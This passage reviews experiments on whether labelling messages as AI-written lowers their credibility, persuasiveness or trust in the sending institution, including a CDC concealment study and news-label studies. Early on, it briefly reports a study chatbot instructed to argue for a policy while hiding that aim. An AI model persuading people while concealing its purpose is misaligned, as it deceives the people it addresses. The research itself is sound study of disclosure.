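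Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label modelled on European rules. In their study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies in July 2026, a week before the EU began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Participants' support shifted by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice before the chat and a banner throughout it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their data ruled out a larger one. The 90% interval includes the possibility that the label reduced the shift by about 2 points, or 16%.

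That is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant difference alone, but the label in this study gave people almost no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had been talking to an AI, whereas readers of a government leaflet don't start out knowing whether AI wrote it.

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that aim. Their support shifted by only 6.3 points. Disclosure can change minds when it gives people new information about whether an argument is fair. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* similarly found that brief messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive, though it still had some effect.

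The main evidence against the claim that labels don't change minds comes from a health topic. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a method similar to that of Boissin and colleagues with 554 British and American adults who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The chatbot lowered their confidence in the theory by about 7 points when they knew it was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a student, journalist or trainee social worker, a gap of 5.88 points (interval 2.58 to 9.17). The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better because people would feel less judged by a machine, but participants saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

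Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that opinion of AI may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Their design may also have widened the gap. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left the most easily persuaded people in the human-label group. They also rewrote the chatbot's replies in a blunter, more human style for both groups, which may have seemed strange from a declared AI. The gap remained in several checks, including one for the gender imbalance that the exclusions produced.

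*Artificial Influence?* offers similar evidence. In its experiment, 1,690 Americans debated one of their false or unsupported beliefs with ChatGPT, which the researchers presented as itself, an expert or another survey participant. Compared with the participant label, the expert label made ChatGPT significantly more persuasive, but the ChatGPT label did not.

Neither experiment compared the AI label with the same conversation under no label, so the results could reflect distrust of AI, the added weight of a human or expert identity, or both. Still, they show that the stated source can change people's views as well as their ratings. In the Ballot experiment, the human label accounted for nearly half of the total persuasive effect of health messages on a hostile audience.

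### Labels that people do not notice

A label can also leave minds unchanged because readers miss it. König and colleagues put a one-sentence disclosure directly beneath a nutrition text. The 41.5% counted as noticing it only had to recall that the text named a source, and just 35% of the 383 Germans who saw the note could say that the source was an AI. Those who could tended to be more educated and to know more about nutrition.

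The group with the note rated the texts 5.21 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 5.38 for the group without it. The gap fell just short of significance (p = 0.061), but became significant when the researchers added back 54 people who had said their answers should not count. If the entire drop came from the 35% who knew an AI was involved, their ratings would have fallen by about half a point. But the researchers found no significant difference in trust between people who had noticed the source and those who had not.

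They did find a difference in willingness to share, which averaged 3.34 out of 7 among those who had noticed the label and 3.83 among those who had not. Noticing was not random, so this may reflect the kind of person who reads small print. The researchers also asked participants to describe the text to a friend in a WhatsApp message. Of the 569 who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. Even readers who notice a label may not mention it when they pass the advice on.

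König and colleagues asked about intentions, such as whether people would follow the advice, but did not measure anyone's view before and after reading, so their experiment adds little to the evidence on persuasion itself. It is useful as a contrast to the other experiments, where a banner or a choice among ten AI models made the label almost impossible to miss.

### From policy arguments to institutional messages

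The experiments on policy arguments differ from a typical public health post in ways that could hide a penalty for disclosing AI authorship. Gallegos and colleagues described their AI as an expert, and they acknowledge that this may have offset a dislike of AI. That could explain why accuracy ratings held up in their experiment but fell in the British one, where the label named ChatGPT without praise. It explains the persuasion result less well, because the plainer label barely changed support for the policy either.

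The content of the messages may matter more. Each of the four carried its own evidence, such as the $18.9 billion that college sports brought in during 2019, so a reader could weigh the argument without trusting the author. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on fact-based messages and could do more to weaken personal appeals. An image, by contrast, is evidence only if it records something that happened, and an AI label indicates that it does not. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD.

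Institutional messages fall between these cases. Advice to fit a carbon monoxide alarm because the gas has no smell includes its own reason. But to believe a statement that a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, readers have to trust an agency's reading of trials they will never see. If an AI label makes them doubt that a qualified person reviewed those trials, it could weaken the statement in a way it would not weaken an argument for paying college athletes.

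The samples may also understate the penalty. Gallegos and colleagues recruited people with long records of approved work on Prolific, 58% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree and 39% of whom used chatbots at least weekly. They also dropped the 124 recruits who failed an attention check. They note that their results may not apply to people unfamiliar with AI. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by randomly sampling the British population, and also found no detectable change in support.

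The largest difference from institutional messages is that, apart from the label, the policy messages had no author, organisation or platform attached. Gallegos and colleagues describe such messages as "less representative of traditional institutional communication". A trusted name could make the label irrelevant, or the label could do more damage because readers expected the institution's own experts to have written the message. The mock BBC page is a partial test, since it carried a well-known name and the label still left support for the policy almost unchanged. But the BBC was reporting on a policy, whereas a health agency asks people to act on its advice.

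## The case that concealment costs more than disclosure

Experiments that compare a labelled message with an unlabelled one assume that no one later learns AI helped write the unlabelled one. In practice, a journalist, a leaked memo or a suspicious reader may reveal this weeks later. The third answer in the research is that an institution loses most at that point. People think slightly less of a message with an AI label, but much less of a sender that used AI and kept quiet about it.

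If AI use carries a mild stigma, an agency that admits to it accepts some harm to its reputation, and readers can take the admission as a sign of honesty. If someone else exposes the AI use, the agency still faces the stigma but gets no credit for honesty, and readers may wonder what else it has left out. Disclosure may lower the rating of only one post, whereas lost trust in the agency could weaken every warning it sends afterwards.

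### The CDC experiment

The main evidence comes from Long and colleagues, who ran their experiment in December 2024 with 1,500 American adults, a sample meant to resemble the national population. Each participant saw four real posts from the CDC's Instagram account, on melanoma, strep throat, safe use of antibiotics and hearing loss. The researchers laid the posts out to look like Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn, chosen at random, and divided participants into five groups:

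- One group saw the posts with no mention of AI.
- One saw a badge and a line in the caption stating that AI had generated the message.
- One saw the same badge and line with "edited" in place of "generated".
- One saw an explicit denial, with a badge that read "Not created with AI".
- One saw the posts with no mention of AI and only afterwards read the notice about news reports that the CDC had concealed its use of AI.

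Participants rated each post, answered two questions about its content and could click a link for more information before moving to the next. They rated the CDC only at the end. The late-disclosure group therefore judged the posts before learning anything about AI, so it served as a second unlabelled group for those outcomes, and only the CDC ratings can show the effect of late disclosure.

The table compares each kind of disclosure with no disclosure. The intervals follow from the paper's coefficients and test statistics.

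| Outcome | Early disclosure (95% interval) | Late disclosure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Message credibility (1–7) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.09) | Measured before the news |
| CDC's trustworthiness (1–7) | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.15) | −0.51 (−0.71 to −0.31) |
| CDC's transparency (1–7) | +0.11 (−0.05 to 0.27) | Lower than with early disclosure (p = 0.002) |
| Quiz answers right | About −3 percentage points (−6 to −1) | Measured before the news |
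| Odds of clicking a link | −5% (−56% to +104%) | Measured before the news |

Message credibility fell by 0.22 SD, or 3% of the scale, which is close to the drops in the news experiments. "Edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI" (−0.20 against −0.16), and the difference was not significant.

Nearly all the damage to the CDC's trustworthiness rating came from the group that read about the concealment afterwards. The rating fell by 0.51 points in that group, but by only 0.01 in the two groups that saw a label on the posts. The paper first reports a pooled drop of 0.18 points across all three groups, which on its own could suggest that an honest label damages the CDC's reputation. The CDC's expertise rating also fell, by 0.19 points, but the paper gives only the pooled figure. The researchers conclude that early disclosure had no effect on the CDC's credibility, although they show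 this only for trustworthiness.

Late disclosure lowered the CDC's perceived trustworthiness by 0.36 SD, a larger effect than any label had on the credibility of the posts. The late group still rated the CDC at about 5.1 out of 7, well above the midpoint.

Long and colleagues write that people who saw an AI label "knew 17% less of the content", but the 17% is a fall in the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Participants got 6.32 of the eight questions right on average, or 79%, which gives odds of about 3.8 to 1. Cutting those odds by 17% leaves about 3.1 to 1, or 76% right. The label therefore lowered the average score by about three percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight. That is a small loss for one reader, but a campaign that reaches a million people would get about 30,000 fewer right answers to each question.

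The researchers suggest that people expect less of AI-made content and process it less deeply. Distraction by the badge is probably not the cause, because people who saw a "Not created with AI" badge learned as much as people who saw no badge.

They also report no effect on clicks, but the data are too thin to show much either way. Participants clicked on only about 8% of the links they saw, and the interval is consistent with the label either halving or doubling the odds of a click.

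The transparency ratings are the weakest part of the case. If admitting to AI use made an agency seem more honest, the two early groups should have rated the CDC as clearly more transparent than the unlabelled groups did. Their ratings were only 0.11 points higher, and the difference was not significant. The late group rated the CDC's transparency significantly lower than the early groups did. If the standard errors resemble those for trustworthiness, that gap is about 0.3 points, which would put the late group only about 0.2 points below people who had heard nothing about AI. Oddly, participants who had just read that the CDC hid something marked it down less for transparency than for trustworthiness.

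Denying AI use did not clearly make posts more credible than not mentioning AI. Compared with participants who saw an AI label, those who saw a denial rated the posts 0.23 points more credible, and those who saw no mention of AI rated them 0.16 points more credible. The 0.07-point difference was not significant (p = 0.23), though the data are consistent with a gain of almost 0.2 points. Long and colleagues infer that people do not suspect AI in professional health posts unless something prompts them, and so need little reassurance.

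### The same test with news

Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, reports a companion experiment with 997 people in which article bylines credited AI alone, AI and a human together, or only a human. Neither AI byline significantly changed how credible, readable or useful people found the article, though the AI bylines' effect on clicking "read more" depended on whether the story was about politics, health or finance. When people learned late that the article's AI use had been concealed, their ratings of the content and the source fell significantly.

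Unlike the CDC study, this experiment includes ratings of the content under late disclosure. If the result holds, exposure can lower belief in an article as well as trust in its publisher. However, Long describes the results as preliminary, and the conference abstract gives no effect sizes.

The finding on bylines conflicts with the CDC study, where a label lowered message credibility, and with most of the news experiments. Sample size may explain the difference. If Long divided the 997 people evenly into four groups, each had about 250, and comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 SD. Typical label penalties are around 0.2 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed one. A byline is also easier to overlook than a badge.

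In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people and organisations lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves, according to an abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website.

### Timing or deception

The late-disclosure notice also accused the CDC of concealment, and Long and colleagues describe the agency on their conference poster as having been "caught". A person with no opinion about AI could still lose trust in the agency after reading the notice. Trust might also have fallen if the news reports had revealed that the CDC was secretly paying a marketing firm to write its posts. The 0.51-point drop therefore combines the effects of AI, timing and deception, which the experiment cannot separate.

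Long and colleagues studied what happens when an organisation tries to hide its AI use and fails. That combination is realistic for an agency considering concealment. Their estimate is a poor guide for an agency that never thought to mention AI, or for one that puts its notice at the end of a page instead of the beginning, because neither has concealed anything on purpose.

The late notice was also harder to miss than the label. The label was a small badge and a line in a caption, which participants saw before answering several sets of questions. The notice appeared in the survey itself, shortly before they rated the CDC. It made a broader claim too, because it concerned the agency's general practice rather than just four posts. Both differences would tend to enlarge the gap between early and late disclosure.

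A cleaner experiment would add two groups. One would learn about the AI afterwards from the CDC itself, with no suggestion of secrecy, to isolate the effect of timing. The other would learn that the agency had hidden something unrelated to AI, to isolate the effect of deception.

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, asked people how acceptable it is to use AI, openly or secretly, to improve one's writing, voice or appearance when communicating. Setionago (2026) reports the figures in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. When 477 British adults rated open and secret use side by side, they gave open use 3.41 out of 5 and secret use 2.72. In a second study, 765 American adults each rated only one of the two. Open use scored 56.87 out of 100 and secret use 53.62, a difference that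 was not significant.

People may therefore object to secrecy mainly when something reminds them that disclosure was an option, as the notice in the CDC experiment did. A news story would probably do the same, since the failure to disclose would be the news. But Purcell and colleagues collected data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and asked about people's own communication, not an institution's.

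### How likely people are to find out

Concealment reduces trust in an agency only if somebody discovers it. If one in ten hidden uses were discovered and each discovery lowered trust by 0.51 points, the average loss would be 0.05 points per concealment. The strength of the case therefore depends on how often concealment is discovered, and discovery can begin with readers suspecting AI themselves.

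Most readers don't seem to suspect that AI wrote a message unless they are told. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from a fictional person called Alex. The email was a thank-you note, an application for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or feedback on a project, and ChatGPT wrote every version. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that AI had generated the whole message, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about who wrote it or that the study concerned AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness and diligence, and the researchers standardised and averaged the ratings.

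| What participants learned about the author | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be Alex or AI | 0.13 |
| AI generated it | −0.94 |

People who were not told who wrote the email judged Alex just as favourably as people who knew Alex had written it, even though 46% of the whole sample had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

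Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strongly people suspected AI once the researchers had raised the possibility. Readers' impression fell by 0.26 (from 0.39 to 0.13), compared with the 1.33 drop (from 0.39 to −0.94) expected if they were certain of AI authorship. If unsure readers average their opinions of a human author and an AI author, weighted by the probability of each, this implies that they put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%. Gallegos and colleagues got a higher figure, 31%, when they asked readers of unlabelled policy messages directly. A direct question may itself create suspicion, so neither figure shows how often people wonder about AI when nobody has brought it up.

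In an article for The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants in total. People who used AI at least every other day penalised messages disclosed as AI-written slightly less than other participants did, but they were no more suspicious of messages with no information about their author. If this pattern holds, public suspicion may not automatically grow as more people use AI.

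Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, measured suspicion outside an experiment by collecting 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and using a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Only 4.4% of the reviews expressed this suspicion. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category. These were critical reviews, and mostly the ones that other customers had voted most helpful, so the rate among ordinary readers is probably lower.

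One reader who notices and tells others is enough to expose concealed AI authorship, even if the average reader is not suspicious. Dibia found a few books where several reviewers independently cited concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or pages filled with ChatGPT's replies. Gardening books had the second-highest rate of suspicion, partly because reviewers noticed invented authors and AI-made pictures. Dibia also cites research in which people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, while most people do little better than chance. Frequent users may not look for AI text in an email from a friend, even if they could recognise it, but a health agency's readers include journalists, doctors and political opponents who have reason to look.

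Software could also make discovery more likely. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026), by a company that studies how people use websites, shows a Google Docs notice telling readers that a section "resembles AI text". It also describes a statistical watermark, a pattern only machines can read, which Anthropic has added to text from its newer Claude models. An agency whose drafts carry such a watermark could not count on its AI use staying hidden. But Zhu and Molnar point out that detection is especially hard when a text mixes human and AI writing, as much institutional writing probably does.

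### Distrust of human writing

If people know that some messages come from AI but not which ones, they may distrust whatever looks machine-made. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) named this the replicant effect in *AI-Mediated Communication*. Their American participants rated how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from profiles that were all written by humans, so anyone who distrusted a profile because it seemed AI-written was distrusting human work.

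In the first experiment, with 389 participants, one group believed that the hosts had written every profile and the other believed that AI had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64. In the second, participants read that some profiles were written by hosts and others by AI, and they guessed which were which. On a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", each step toward AI was associated with a 2.5-point drop in trust in the host for profiles that earlier raters had found trustworthy, and a 0.8-point drop for the rest.

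Guessing and distrust could influence each other, since a reader who dislikes a profile may decide that a machine wrote it. The third experiment therefore used profiles that separate raters had picked in advance, 15 that seemed AI-written and 15 that seemed human. When participants believed that hosts had written everything, they trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more, by 1.8 points. When they knew that the set was mixed, the AI-like profiles lost 3.1 points relative to the others without labels, 4.4 with labels and 5.0 when participants had to guess the author first. Knowing that the set was mixed therefore produced most of the loss that labels did.

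*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that later researchers have found the effect in chats, online dating and email. It also notes that people often look for misleading signs of AI, such as wordiness or grammatical errors. Joos and colleagues conclude that distrust of "AI-sounding" text probably falls on the wrong writer about as often as the right one. Mistakes can have serious consequences. Molnar told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that a growing number of lawsuits accuse colleges of failing or expelling students because of suspected AI use.

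Readers may suspect an agency of using AI even when it hasn't, so saying nothing about authorship may not be safe. Participants in the Airbnb experiments took personal details and a chatty style as signs of a human author, and bulleted lists as a sign of AI. A typical public health fact sheet has many lists and no personal details. Long and colleagues found little sign of suspicion towards the CDC's posts in 2024, but those posts were mostly pictures with a caption.

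An agency that writes everything itself could respond by denying that it used AI, and one group in the CDC experiment saw such a denial. Readers who are already suspicious may not believe it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people punished others for using language models even though doing so left them worse off. They punished those who reported low use more harshly than those whose low use they could observe directly. That experiment concerned individuals, and an agency has more to lose from a lie, but the result suggests that a denial works best with people who were not already suspicious.

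### Exposure outside the laboratory

Documented cases are less dramatic than the scenario in the CDC experiment, and they lack measurements of trust. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a memo at the news site Business Insider that allowed staff to draft with AI, possibly without telling readers. The media newsletter Status made the memo public, so readers learned of the policy but not of any particular article that had misled them. The Darden article also cites a Trusting News survey in which 87% of people wanted to know why reporters had used AI and 92% wanted proof that a human had checked the result. Those answers suggest a policy of silence would disappoint many readers, but don't show how much trust the site lost when the memo came out.

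Some public bodies reveal that they had been using AI without saying so. *The AI Transparency Trap*, an article by Van Buren County, Michigan, acknowledges that AI is "already quietly reshaping" how the county drafts reports and manages public communications. It also warns that telling the public about AI can reduce trust. Long and colleagues did not test this kind of late disclosure, which the institution made itself, without a reporter accusing it of anything.

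A real exposure could also do more damage than the one in the experiment. The CDC posts were accurate and professionally made, so participants could object only to the secrecy. If a reporter discovers AI use because a leaflet cites a study that does not exist, the public learns about the error and the concealment together, and could lose trust in both the agency's competence and its honesty. However, the CDC experiment measured trust within minutes of the news, and people may forget a story about Instagram posts within weeks.

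The CDC's current practice does not fit neatly into early or late disclosure. A reporter who revealed AI use in one of the agency's Instagram posts would be repeating what it had already published in a notice on its website, which few readers of the post would have seen. Some readers might accept the notice as openness, and others might dismiss it as small print.

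## Does the penalty depend on what readers think the AI did?

On its website, the CDC discloses that AI helps create some of its material and promises that experts review it. How much this promise helps depends on why AI labels lower belief. Some readers may object to any use of AI, and a promise of review would do little to reassure them. Others may take "AI-generated" to mean that a machine did everything and nobody checked the result. An agency could correct that assumption by explaining what its staff did, and so disclose its use of AI without losing much credibility.

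Researchers can test what causes the penalty by keeping the label the same and varying what they tell readers about the AI's role. If readers object to any use of AI, the penalty should stay about the same whatever the AI did. But if they assume the AI did everything, the penalty should shrink as they learn that people did more of the work.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Altay and Gilardi tested this in their second experiment, in March 2024, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant rated ten headlines for accuracy and said how willing they were to share each one. One group saw no labels. Four groups saw a label on every AI-written headline. Three of those four first read a definition of "AI-generated", answered a question about it and read it again, so few of them can have missed the definition.

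| Definition that participants read | Effect of the label, against no labels (six-point scales, accuracy and sharing combined) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.03) |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article; AI improved clarity and style | About +0.04, not significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources; AI wrote a first draft | About +0.01, not significant |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.01) |

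The two middle figures are approximate because they come from the paper's reported gaps between groups. The penalty disappeared when readers were told that a journalist wrote the article or gave the AI its sources. People given no definition reacted almost exactly like people told that AI had done everything.

Participants who had read no definition of the label agreed most strongly that it meant AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7), and they tended to disagree that it meant AI had chosen the topic (3.29). This suggests that the scepticism comes from the belief that AI did the writing, but the full-automation definition combined writing and topic choice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

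The penalty in this experiment was small, at 2% of the scale. The interval around the first-draft figure runs from roughly −0.07 to +0.09, so part of the penalty could have remained. Among the Americans, only the definition with the least AI help differed significantly from no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume there was no human supervision, but they varied only who chose the topic and who wrote the text, and no definition mentioned checking. Readers may expect someone to revise a "first draft", but the experiment did not test telling them that someone had.

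Altay and Gilardi point out that in earlier experiments, Longoni and colleagues, and Toff and Simon (2023), told participants that the AI worked with little or no human involvement. The penalties found in those experiments may not predict well how people would react if an agency described a mixture of human and AI work.

### Changing a word or two

A badge on a social media post has no room for a definition. On the CDC's posts, Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "edited by AI" and "generated by AI". Altay and Gilardi doubt that small changes of wording matter, because "article generated", "text generated" and "written by an AI reporter" have all produced similar penalties. "Edited by AI" may not reassure readers, since it can suggest that nobody looked at the text after the AI edited it.

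*Are all uses of AI created equal?* (Merle, Schneider and Krueger, 2026) found much larger differences between labels. In October 2025, 415 Americans read a 120-word story about a fashion trend, laid out either as a Reuters report or as a post on a marketing company's blog. A label near the headline described the story as AI-generated, AI-assisted or AI-influenced. Average message credibility was 3.85 out of 7 for "generated", 4.41 for "assisted" and 5.03 for "influenced".

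The gap between the top and bottom labels is 1.18 points, or about 0.76 SD, more than three times the effect of labelling the CDC's posts. The study's design may explain part of this gap. Each story had a footnote that included all three terms, so readers could compare their label with the others, and people usually react more strongly when they can compare. The researchers also dropped 85 of the 500 participants, mostly for failing to recall the label, so the results describe attentive readers.

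The experiment had no unlabelled group, so although "AI-influenced" scored higher than "AI-generated", it may still have scored lower than the same story with no label. "AI-generated" scored lowest of the three terms even though the footnote defined it to include human editing. No version of the footnote left out human editing, so it is unclear whether mentioning it helped.

### Naming the task or the share

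Newsrooms use AI for many tasks besides writing, and a disclosure can name the task. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) compared such disclosures in a conjoint experiment with 683 people. In a conjoint experiment, each participant sees several descriptions whose features all vary at random. If the descriptions were of news articles, for example, the outlet, the topic and the AI's task might vary. The researchers would then compare the average rating of all articles translated by AI with that of all articles made without AI. If the averages were 4.7 and 4.9, the penalty for AI translation would be 0.2 points. The outlets and topics could not explain the gap because they vary at random.

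This design lets researchers compare many tasks in one study and collect several judgements from each person. But it also puts the AI's role in a short list of features, where it is hard to miss, and encourages people to compare descriptions, which tends to increase aversion to AI. Conjoint results are therefore better for ranking tasks than for predicting the penalty on a real web page.

Mattis and colleagues found that disclosing AI use lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news for every task they tested, though by different amounts. This suggests that the penalty doesn't come only from readers assuming full automation, because naming a limited task should then have removed it for at least some tasks. The effects also depended on people's politics and how much they knew about AI in journalism, and the study identified five groups with distinct preferences.

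*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes two experiments with a similar implication, run by Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota and Trusting News, an organisation that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust. In the first, 3,995 Americans read a story from an invented news organisation. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents made the organisation seem slightly but significantly less trustworthy. Disclosing that AI had written a first draft, which a person then revised, also made it seem less trustworthy, but not significantly.

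When AI only transcribes, the journalist still does all the writing, so an objection to machine authorship cannot explain the result for that task. In the second experiment, 2,008 people saw stories from USA Today or the Swiss broadcaster's international site, Swissinfo, with a link to the outlet's AI policy. Disclosing AI translation made almost no difference to trust, and the drop from disclosing an AI summary was not statistically significant. The well-known outlets, the policy links or the choice of tasks could each explain the milder reaction.

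An agency could also disclose how much of a text came from AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 people in Japan to read texts ranging from an apology letter to a report on a natural disaster and rate the fictitious author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written every text. The higher the stated share, the further the author's ratings fell on all five measures, including trustworthiness and competence.

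Participants' explanations follow the same pattern. In 183 comments, participants called the AI use appropriate or saw no reason to change a rating, and 68% of these comments concerned texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Of 103 complaints that the author made too little effort, 77 concerned texts with a stated share of 50% or more. The most common complaint was about credibility and expertise. It came up most often for informative texts, which are the closest to a health agency's messages. One reader, told that AI had produced 80% of such a text, wrote that "it's unclear whether the author has actually verified that information".

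That reader wanted to know about checking, which the percentage doesn't measure. The size of the drops is less reliable than their direction, because people who answer the same questions twice, with news about AI in between, may guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds. The ratings were also of individual authors rather than institutions, and the largest drops were for personal writing such as thank-you letters.

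People who knew more about AI reacted less harshly in Nakano and colleagues' study. Merle and colleagues found no such pattern for their labels, which surprised them, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*.

### Statements of human review

Some newsrooms already state that a person checked the text. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* describes how Express, a German tabloid, publishes its AI-written articles under the invented byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. Express adds a note that the editorial team edited and checked the text, and names the editor responsible. In a Trusting News survey of 2,000 Americans, people said they felt more comfortable when they knew that journalists oversaw the AI's work.

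Trusting News tested the effect of such statements in its first experiment. One group saw no label, and another saw a label stating that no AI was used. The remaining groups saw disclosures that grew in steps:

- AI was used.
- AI was used, and how.
- AI was used, how, and that a person reviewed the work.
- AI was used, how, that a person reviewed the work, and why the newsroom used it.

Confidence in the news organisation rose as the disclosure became more detailed, but it was still highest among people who saw no label or a denial of AI use. Trusting News concludes that learning about the AI affected people more than the explanations reassured them. The extra detail mainly helped people who generally trust the news, and they also lost the most confidence when they saw a disclosure. People who distrust the news had little confidence in the organisation whichever version they read.

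The published summary gives no effect sizes for the individual steps, so it is unclear how much the review statement contributed. Such a statement may also fail to reassure some people. When the newsrooms working with Trusting News surveyed their audiences, 30% of respondents said news organisations should never use AI, although people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, got the opposite result for detailed disclosures. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the answers of the 34 who had noticed the disclosures. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. Then 16 people read articles with a single line about AI use, and 18 read articles with a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, stated that human editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting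 errors.

Trust in the articles averaged 10.3 out of 15 with no disclosure, 10.4 with a one-line disclosure and 9.9 with a paragraph-long one. Only the drop for lifestyle articles was significant, and trust in political articles hardly changed. Half the participants said they would subscribe to the invented outlet when it disclosed nothing, compared with 4 of the 18 who read the paragraph disclosing heavy AI use. Yet after seeing both disclosures at the end, 22 people preferred the paragraph and 11 the single line. Eight of those 11 suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail.

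Trust fell even when the disclosure paragraph included a promise of human review, but this is weak evidence that such promises backfire. The session without disclosure always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any later change. Only the comparison between the one-line disclosure and the paragraph was randomized, and it involved 16 people against 18. The paragraph also contained much besides the promise of review, including a list of AI tasks that was not in the one-line disclosure.

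Detailed disclosures contain very different things in these studies. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 60 Chinese school pupils, found that a detailed label greatly reduced pupils' willingness to share news posts with AI-made images. The label added technical information and a caution, which gives readers another reason to doubt the content. Altay and Gilardi report that the penalty Toff and Simon found shrank greatly when an article listed the sources the AI had used, which lets readers check the content.

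In Trusting News's first experiment, people were more likely to notice labels that contained more information. A longer label can therefore lower belief more overall, even if it lowers belief less among the people who notice it. Suppose that 40% of readers notice a short label and rate the post 0.3 points lower, while 80% notice a longer one that mentions human review and rate the post 0.2 points lower. The average loss across all readers is 0.12 points for the short label and 0.16 for the longer one.

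### Which results can bear weight

The experiments differ greatly in how small an effect they could detect. The table gives the smallest difference between two groups that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming equal groups where a study does not report their sizes. The real figures are somewhat smaller because participants gave more than one rating.

| Experiment | People analysed | People per group | Smallest detectable difference (SD) | Unlabelled comparison |
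|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting News, first experiment | 3,995 | About 670 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | 3,001 | About 600 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Merle and colleagues | 415 | About 138 | 0.34 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 60 | 20 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Prajod and colleagues | 34 | 16 and 18 | 0.96 | Always shown first |

Only the two largest experiments could reliably detect a typical label penalty of about 0.2 SD, and a change in its size is harder to detect. Their results differ somewhat. Altay and Gilardi found no detectable penalty once readers knew that a journalist had done much of the work, while Trusting News found that explanations recovered only part of the lost confidence. But Altay and Gilardi asked readers about the headlines and Trusting News asked about the organisation, and an explanation might repair belief in a text more easily than confidence in a newsroom.

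Much of the penalty for a bare "AI-generated" label probably comes from readers assuming that AI did all the work. That assumption doesn't explain the whole penalty, because Mattis and colleagues found a loss for every task and Trusting News found one for transcription. Schilke and Reimann, in *The transparency dilemma*, likewise found that the loss of trust persisted however people framed the disclosure. There is no evidence that a statement of human review fully restores belief, and the evidence against adding more detail comes from very small samples.

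A larger experiment could settle the question about review. It would use one accurate health post from a real agency, measure both message credibility and persuasion, and divide people at random into five groups:

- The post alone.
- The post with "AI wrote the first draft".
- The same disclosure, followed by "A doctor at the agency checked it".
- The same disclosure, followed by an equally long neutral sentence, such as the date of publication.
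- The post with the sentence about the doctor and no mention of AI.

The neutral sentence would show whether length alone makes a difference. The group shown a doctor's approval with no mention of AI is needed because a doctor's approval could raise belief in any post. With about 1,570 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, half a typical penalty. If the doctor-checked AI draft scored as high as the post alone, but lower than the post with a doctor's approval and no mention of AI, the doctor's review would be offsetting the penalty without removing its cause.

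## Does distrust of AI spread to the institution?

A health post is relevant for a week or two, but the agency that published it needs people's trust for years. If an AI label lowers trust in the agency as well as in the post, people may also doubt later messages, including ones that staff wrote without AI. Researchers call this spread of trust or distrust between linked things trust transfer. Showing that AI labels cause it requires separate evidence for three steps: the label lowers trust in the post, the distrust spreads to the agency, and it then carries over to later messages.

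- **People distrust AI for the task in question.** Researchers can test this by asking people to rate an AI and a person who do the same work.
- **The label links the AI to the sender.** Readers have to notice the label and hold the sender responsible for using AI, and not, for example, the platform that attached the label.
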